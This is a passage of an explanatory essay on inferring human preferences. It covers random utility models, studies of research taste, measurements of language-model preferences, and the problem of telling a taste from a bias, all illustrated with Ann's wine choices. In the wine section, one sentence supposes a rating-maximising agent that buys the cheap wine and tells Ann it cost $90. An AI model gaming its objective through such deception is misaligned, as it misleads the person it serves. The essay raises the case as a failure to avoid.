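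The winners of these comparisons don't follow p itself. A winner only has to beat one random rival, so unlikely possibilities win too often and the distribution of winners is usually too flat. Mikkola and colleagues prove that, after a suitable change of coordinates, the two distributions still rise and fall in the same directions:

slope of log p(x) = τ(x) × slope of log p_winner(x)

The correction τ(x) depends on x and on the noise. The researchers used an estimate of it to recover complicated beliefs of simulated experts from hundreds to thousands of comparisons.

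They note that recovering p exactly requires the right noise family and the right scale. They treat both as known, but report a check indicating that the method is robust to this choice. Some robustness is expected because a suitably scaled probit curve never differs from the logistic curve by more than about one percentage point. A wrong scale causes larger errors. If the true scale is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, something the expert considers four times as likely as an alternative will appear only twice as likely, although the most likely possibility stays the same.

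Pooling the café's customers, however, changed which drink came first. An analyst with limited time should therefore probably worry more about whether the answers come from different people, moods or priorities than about the exact shape of the noise.

### Learning a model of each person

A *pooled model* gives each option one utility for everybody. A *personal model* also learns something about who is answering. In the simplest version, each person belongs to one of a few groups. Suppose 60% of customers are coffee drinkers and 40% are tea drinkers, and everyone picks her favourite 95% of the time. If a new customer orders tea, the chance that she is a tea drinker rises from 40% to

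0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 93%

and a second tea raises it to 99.6%. The pooled model would still offer her coffee.

Groups are often too crude, so analysts also give each person her own weights on a shared set of features, as Higashi did for faces and artworks. They use everyone's answers to find the features, and each person's own answers to determine only her weights. Each person then needs to answer far fewer questions, but the method assumes that people differ only in how they weigh the same features. For someone who has answered nothing yet, the best guess is the population's average weights, and her answers gradually move the estimate away from that average.

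### Research taste in a community

Scientists use "taste" to mean a colleague's sense of which research problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Whether that taste belongs to a community or to individuals affects what a model of it should learn.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that scientific taste is a community's shared verdict, and they use citations to measure it. They built 720,341 pairs from a set of 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. They trained language models to read both titles and abstracts, reason about them and predict which paper had more citations. They used reinforcement learning instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction and 0 otherwise.

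A model with 30 billion parameters improved from 69.7% to 82.7% on test pairs, slightly above OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. So there is a shared pattern that a model can learn without anyone writing it down. Pairs with a large difference in citations are easier, though.

Tong and colleagues also used this judge to train a second model to propose research ideas, and its ideas did better than those of the model it started from. But language models fell well short of matching whole research communities in *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the work of communities in four areas of computing. The models were better at identifying a community's research directions than at turning them into the concrete approaches it later pursues.

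### Research taste in individuals

Researchers often disagree about which research proposals are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers judged each group of proposals, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed with those of researchers outside their pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

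After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence. This was agreement with the pair who had not taken part in that discussion, so people giving way to their partners can't explain the rise. Baig and colleagues suggest that the discussions removed errors such as misreadings. They then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored clearly differently, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs.

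The language models Baig and colleagues tested scored between about 41% and 60%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, but someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The researchers describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and the other models' scores as consistent with guessing.

Some of these errors have little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the researchers had been told to ignore this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

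Tong and colleagues' models had hundreds of thousands of examples to learn from, while the models in *TASTE* had at most a few in their instructions, so the two results don't conflict. The tests also measure different parts of taste. Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which researchers were confident and scores were far apart, which removed much of the noise but probably also some real differences of opinion. Without a retest, we can't tell from the initial 53% how much of each there was.

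Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, try to model those private tastes. A language model scores each proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for everyone. What differs is how a researcher turns them into a preference:

U = Σ (population weight + personal adjustment) × difference in score + conditional rules

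Suppose, again with invented figures, that proposal A scores 2 points higher than B on novelty and 1 point lower on generality. With population weights of 0.5 on each, A is ahead by 0.5. A researcher with weights of 0.2 on novelty and 0.8 on generality prefers B by 0.4. A pooled model would treat her choice as an error, although it follows from the same scores and her own weights.

A conditional rule can express preferences that no fixed set of weights can. For example, a researcher might value novelty only in a proposal that includes a practical way to test the idea.

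In training, a "teacher" model receives the outcomes of research directions and uses them to correct the criteria and rules of a "student" model, which receives only what was known when the proposal was written. This produces population weights, which each researcher's own comparisons then adjust. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms made 15 comparisons each. Fan and colleagues report that their model captured sharply different tastes, including opposite preferences between the same two proposals, and that the conditional rules recovered some conflicts that new weights alone missed.

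Fifteen answers are very few for estimating six weights, let alone extra rules. Fan and colleagues guard against overfitting by starting from the population and keeping a rule only if it improves predictions of answers left out of the fitting, without making any correct prediction wrong. With so few answers, a rule could still pass by luck. The six criteria also limit what the model can learn. If a researcher likes some quality that nobody has named, the model will treat the effect of that preference as noise, as other models built on stated criteria do.

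### Measuring what language models prefer

Researchers have also used random utility models to measure the preferences of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models had to reply with "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and chose later pairs to be as informative as possible.

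They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, in which every outcome has its own average utility μ and its own variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. With variances of 2, that falls to 69%. The model is more flexible than the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every outcome the same amount of noise, but it still assumes that the noise is independent across outcomes.

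Larger models gave more decisive answers, and a utility function fitted their choices better. In the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% if each answer were settled by a coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their results show that the choices were not random. But a utility function can represent any complete and transitive set of choices, so the fit alone doesn't establish that a language model likes anything, or that it would act on these preferences in other settings.

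A language model that always replies "A" will appear to choose each outcome half the time once the researchers combine the results from both orders of presentation, and the Thurstonian model will represent this as indifference. Looking at the two orders separately would reveal the habit. An analyst can also ask a language model the same question hundreds of times without it remembering earlier answers, which is impossible with Ann.

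When a model splits its answers evenly between two outcomes, repeating the question can't show whether it is indifferent between them or has no ranking of them, because the format allows only "A" or "B". Adding a slightly better version of one outcome, as in the test with the two teas, would help distinguish the two cases.

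## Telling a taste from a mistake

Suppose Ann enjoys a red wine more when a waiter tells her it is expensive. She rates it 5 out of 10 when he says the bottle costs $10, and 7 when he says it costs $90. (All figures about Ann in this section are invented.) The difference is the same every time, so it isn't noise, and someone who retested her would count it as part of her stable taste.

A formal agent that orders for Ann has to decide whether this liking is worth paying for. The price may be part of what she enjoys, as a good glass is for other people, in which case the agent should sometimes buy the expensive bottle. But if she cares only about flavour and knowing the price makes her overrate it, the agent should buy the cheap bottle and save her $80. Her ratings fit both explanations. An agent that simply aimed for high ratings at low cost would buy the cheap wine and tell her it cost $90.

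### One set of choices, four explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. It divides a person into a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into choices. The planner contains all her reasoning, including her biases. An observer sees only the choices, and many pairs of reward function and planner produce the same ones.

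Suppose a restaurant sells one wine under two labels, at $10 and $90, and Ann always orders the $90 bottle.

| Explanation | Reward for the $90 bottle | Reward for the $10 bottle | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taste for expensive wine | 1 | 0 | Choose the higher reward |
| A mistake about flavour | 0 | 1 | Add 2 to the reward of the more expensive bottle, then choose the higher total |
| The opposite taste, pursued perversely | −1 | 0 | Choose the lower reward |
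| No preference | 0 | 0 | Choose the $90 bottle whatever the rewards are |

The planner in the last row would produce the same choice with any reward function. This alone proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so collecting more data wouldn't help. The problem is also worse than the arbitrary scale of a utility function, because changing the scale doesn't change how the bottles are ranked, whereas these explanations rank them differently.

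### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function gives the person's choices, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the choices alone.

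The "no preference" explanation is barely longer than that minimum, because it only adds an instruction to ignore the rewards. An extreme version of the "taste" explanation is also very short. It gives a reward of 1 to whatever Ann would do and 0 to everything else, so even her slips count as things she wanted. Reversing any explanation takes only two minus signs, one for the reward function and one for the planner, so choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a taste from its opposite.

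A realistic explanation has to include many facts about bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it more complex than the absurd explanations. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is one character long.

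None of this matters to a restaurant that only wants to predict Ann's orders. The observer can't rule out from the data alone that Ann is pursuing what she hates, though no one seriously believes it. Ruling it out takes an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative". The mild assumption that people generally try to get what they want removes the last two rows of the table. That leaves the taste and the mistake, the two possibilities that would matter to an agent acting for Ann.

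### Why tastes without reasons are the hard case

Some mistakes are easy to recognise. In certain energy markets, suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that an economist can reasonably treat these choices as mistakes. Ann also pays more for an identical product, but she enjoys the wine more when it is expensive, whereas customers presumably don't enjoy electricity more when it is expensive.

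We can also use a person's reasons to find a mistake. If the greengrocer who taps his melons keeps picking unripe ones, he is failing by his own standard. We can't check a non-rational preference this way. If we ask Ann why she likes bitter coffee, she can only say that she does, and she may give the same answer about expensive wine. Her lack of a reason is no more evidence of a mistake about the wine than about the coffee.

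Three cases involving chocolate show how similar a bias and a taste can look. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, including chocolates. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, and hardly anyone would defend it as a real preference for paying prices close to a number they have just seen. Now suppose people pay less for the same chocolates when the seller is rude. Some would call this a bias, because the chocolates haven't changed, while others think good manners are worth paying for. Finally, paying more for delicious chocolates than for disgusting ones is obviously a preference.

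In each case, one detail changes and the price changes with it. A model fitted to the prices would represent all three the same way, with a number for the effect of each detail. To call one effect a bias and another a taste, the modeller has to know what the details mean to people.

It might help to measure enjoyment as well as price. A high social security number may raise someone's bid, but it probably doesn't make the chocolate taste better. Ann does enjoy the expensive wine more, and if Parfit is right that likings of present sensations can't be irrational, that enjoyment isn't a mistake. She could still draw a mistaken conclusion from it, such as that she would like the wine just as much from an unmarked decanter. This approach also needs the normative assumption that the agent should serve enjoyment.

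### Assuming which errors people make

The most common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose better options more often but make random errors, as in the Bradley-Terry model when its randomness is interpreted as error. This rules out the perverse explanation. But it also means counting every regular pattern as a preference, so we would conclude that Ann likes expensive wine without considering the alternative.

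A modeller could instead build a list of known biases into the planner. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that the results depend on which biases psychologists have discovered so far, since the model will treat any bias missing from the list as a preference. Learning the biases from the same data brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

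Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume *resource rationality*, the idea that many apparent errors come from using limited time and attention sensibly. Ann may be judging wine by its price because tasting carefully takes effort. If so, the price should matter less when she has plenty of time, or once she learns that the restaurant sets its prices at random. If it matters just as much, that is some evidence that she has a taste for expensive wine. The assumption also makes the perverse explanation unlikely, because choosing the worst option saves no effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that it "may avoid" the problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier judged related ideas extremely difficult to apply.

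Resource rationality also gives more weight to choices that people make after longer thought. That is sensible when someone is choosing a pension, but doubtful for tastes. In the poster experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the women who analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied with their posters weeks later than the women who had not.

Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, shows how much irrationality an analyst can allow and still measure someone's utilities. The agent's degrees of belief may contradict one another, and she may overlook logical consequences or fail to maximise expected utility in complicated choices. She mainly needs orderly preferences among outcomes and simple gambles, each with one outcome if some condition holds and another if it doesn't. Her degree of belief in the condition is then

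belief = (value of the gamble − value of the worse outcome) / (value of the better outcome − value of the worse outcome)

Suppose a good wine has a utility of 1 for Ann and a poor one has a utility of 0. She values a gamble that gives her the good wine if it rains, and the poor one otherwise, at 0.75. She values the same gamble on "rain or snow" at 0.25. Her degrees of belief are therefore 0.75 for rain and 0.25 for rain or snow, which is incoherent because rain or snow can't be less likely than rain. Elliott's theorem allows this and still gives the wines definite utilities. A weaker version of the theorem also allows her to be inconsistent about a single condition. If one gamble implies that her belief in rain is 1/2 and another implies 1/4, the theorem gives the range from 1/4 to 1/2.

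Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies here, because the utilities are unique only if the analyst assumes that Ann values these simple gambles by their expected utility. Elliott also starts from preferences, which he treats as mental states separate from choices, so the analyst must already have inferred Ann's preferences from her behaviour. The theorem allows for errors of belief and logic, but it can't identify an error of liking. If Ann prefers wine she believes is expensive, the theorem simply assigns that wine a higher utility.

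### Asking people which influences they endorse

Ann could settle the matter by saying whether she wants the price to affect her. *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes a model in which a person's revealed preferences combine a reward function with a bias term, and an influence counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one. If Ann says she wishes she could ignore the price, the agent subtracts its effect and orders the $10 bottle. If she is happy to enjoy a wine more because it is expensive, the agent treats the effect as a taste.

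People's views about their own choices can conflict too. In a well-known story, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie rather than blueberry. When the waitress tells him there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people wouldn't want to choose like this, so they might endorse a rule that options they don't take shouldn't affect their choice. But a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks the same rule, because she will switch to a smaller slice if somebody removes the largest. She would probably keep her manners and make an exception to the rule. The agent therefore needs to know what she thinks of both her tastes and her rules. *Learning (meta-)preferences* allows three levels of meta-preferences above ordinary preferences, with higher levels overriding lower ones.

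An agent that asks about endorsement can influence the answers through its choice of questions. The post suggests using evidence that the agent can't affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. But what people say about themselves is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires assuming that they are sincere and know their own minds. The choice-blindness experiments found that people will readily defend a choice they never made.

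Letting higher-level preferences override lower-level ones is also questionable for tastes. Someone might be embarrassed by how much she loves sentimental pop songs and wish that she didn't. If her music player removed them for that reason, it would protect her self-image but reduce her enjoyment. Her wish is good evidence that she is conflicted, but weaker evidence that her love of the songs is a mistake.

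### Asking other people

People often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so people who agree must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. An AI system could try to learn those assumptions from people's judgments.

This should work well for social security numbers, but people agree less consistently about other cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

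With tastes, there is also a risk that a majority may mistake an unusual liking for an irrational one just because few people share it. It seems safer to ask whether a kind of influence, such as a price label, should affect anyone's choice than whether a particular liking is reasonable.

The agent can act without being certain. Suppose the expensive bottle costs $80 more and, if Ann's liking is a taste, gives her extra enjoyment worth $100. Buying it gains her $20 if the liking is a taste and loses her $80 if it is a mistake. If q is the probability that it is a taste, the agent should buy the bottle only when

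20q > 80(1 − q)

which means when q is above 80%. If 70% of people consider it a taste and the agent adopts that figure as its probability, it should order the cheap bottle. That last step is itself an assumption, since opinion about people in general may be a poor guide to Ann.

### Whether there is a true preference underneath

All these remedies depend on the assumption that Ann has a true preference which her errors distort. Many behavioural economists assume the same when they try to reconstruct what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*. They object that this approach treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, without explaining psychologically how that agent forms its preferences.

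In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes doesn't seem like a good reason to value it twice as much, but the difference doesn't show which price is wrong. In another experiment, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they decided in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. Again, the inconsistency doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar was the better choice.

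Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. SuperReasoner is Joe without limits on his attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination towards the more prominent one, and Joe has no hidden preference for an economist to recover.

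This is the earlier problem of incomplete preferences in another setting. An article from LSE similarly argues that desires for things like tastiness are vague and that people can weigh them in several permissible ways. Inconsistent choices may therefore involve no mistake. *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* suggests that a stable commitment to some value can settle cases like Joe's, though not every choice. A commitment to healthy eating would favour the fruit, but few people have a comparable commitment about wine.

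Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that economists don't need an inner agent. They can require preferences to be well informed and reasonably consistent, then check which of a person's preferences qualify, whatever psychological process produced them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* also defends purification by appealing to how preferences fit together rather than how people reason.

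Fumagalli's main illustration is a criterion from the economists Bernheim and Rangel. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the other when the first is available. If her choice depends on something the economist considers irrelevant to her welfare, the criterion leaves the answer open unless she is demonstrably mistaken about what the options are. This avoids the inner agent but often leaves options unranked. Given a choice between the mug and $5, a typical owner would keep the mug and a typical chooser would take the money, so the criterion wouldn't rank the two. Similarly, if Ann prefers the wine to a beer only when she hears that the wine is expensive, neither drink is unambiguously better for her.

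Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, conclude that there is no consensus and that theorists should state which values they rely on. The value they most want to keep is *normative individualism*, the view that an option can't be better for someone if she would never choose it, and must be better if she would choose it in every context. If Ann ordered the $90 bottle in every context, this view would rule out the perverse explanation, the explanation that she has no preference, and the mistake. But if she chose the $10 bottle in a blind tasting, it would leave the question open.

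Two further values then conflict. Under *consumer sovereignty*, each choice Ann makes is right for her in its own context, so the label matters whenever she can see it. *Normative context-independence* requires one ranking for all contexts, so the theorist must decide whether the label is relevant. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty that allows for errors, but Ann's choices can't show which value is correct.

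### Starting from values instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem starts with treating preferences as basic. A preference only orders two options and doesn't indicate why the person favours one. Without knowing why, an AI system is unlikely to extend her preferences to new options in ways she would accept.

One proposed model has three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as beauty, humour or health. She then weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, leaving some options unranked, and finally she decides. For Ann's wine, the standards might be flavour and a sense of occasion. The high price is part of her taste if it adds to the sense of occasion, but it may be misleading her if it raises her estimate of the flavour. Overall ratings can't separate these effects, but asking her about each standard might, as long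 as she can tell the standards apart.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. This fits a choice of career better than a choice of coffee, because a non-rational preference has no further reasons behind it. Their model can include such a preference as one of the evaluations, but the agent must then decide whether it deserves weight, which was the original question.

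They also argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on, instead of maximising anyone's preferences. Such standards could forbid an assistant to lie about the price of wine, even if lying would raise Ann's rating. They could also require it to tell her that her ratings depend on the label and ask what she wants. If she kept ordering the $90 bottle after learning that the $10 one contained the same wine, a false belief about the contents could no longer explain her choice. If she switched to the $10 bottle, the assistant couldn't tell from her order whether it had corrected a mistake or destroyed a taste, because the news might have spoiled her pleasure in the expensive one.
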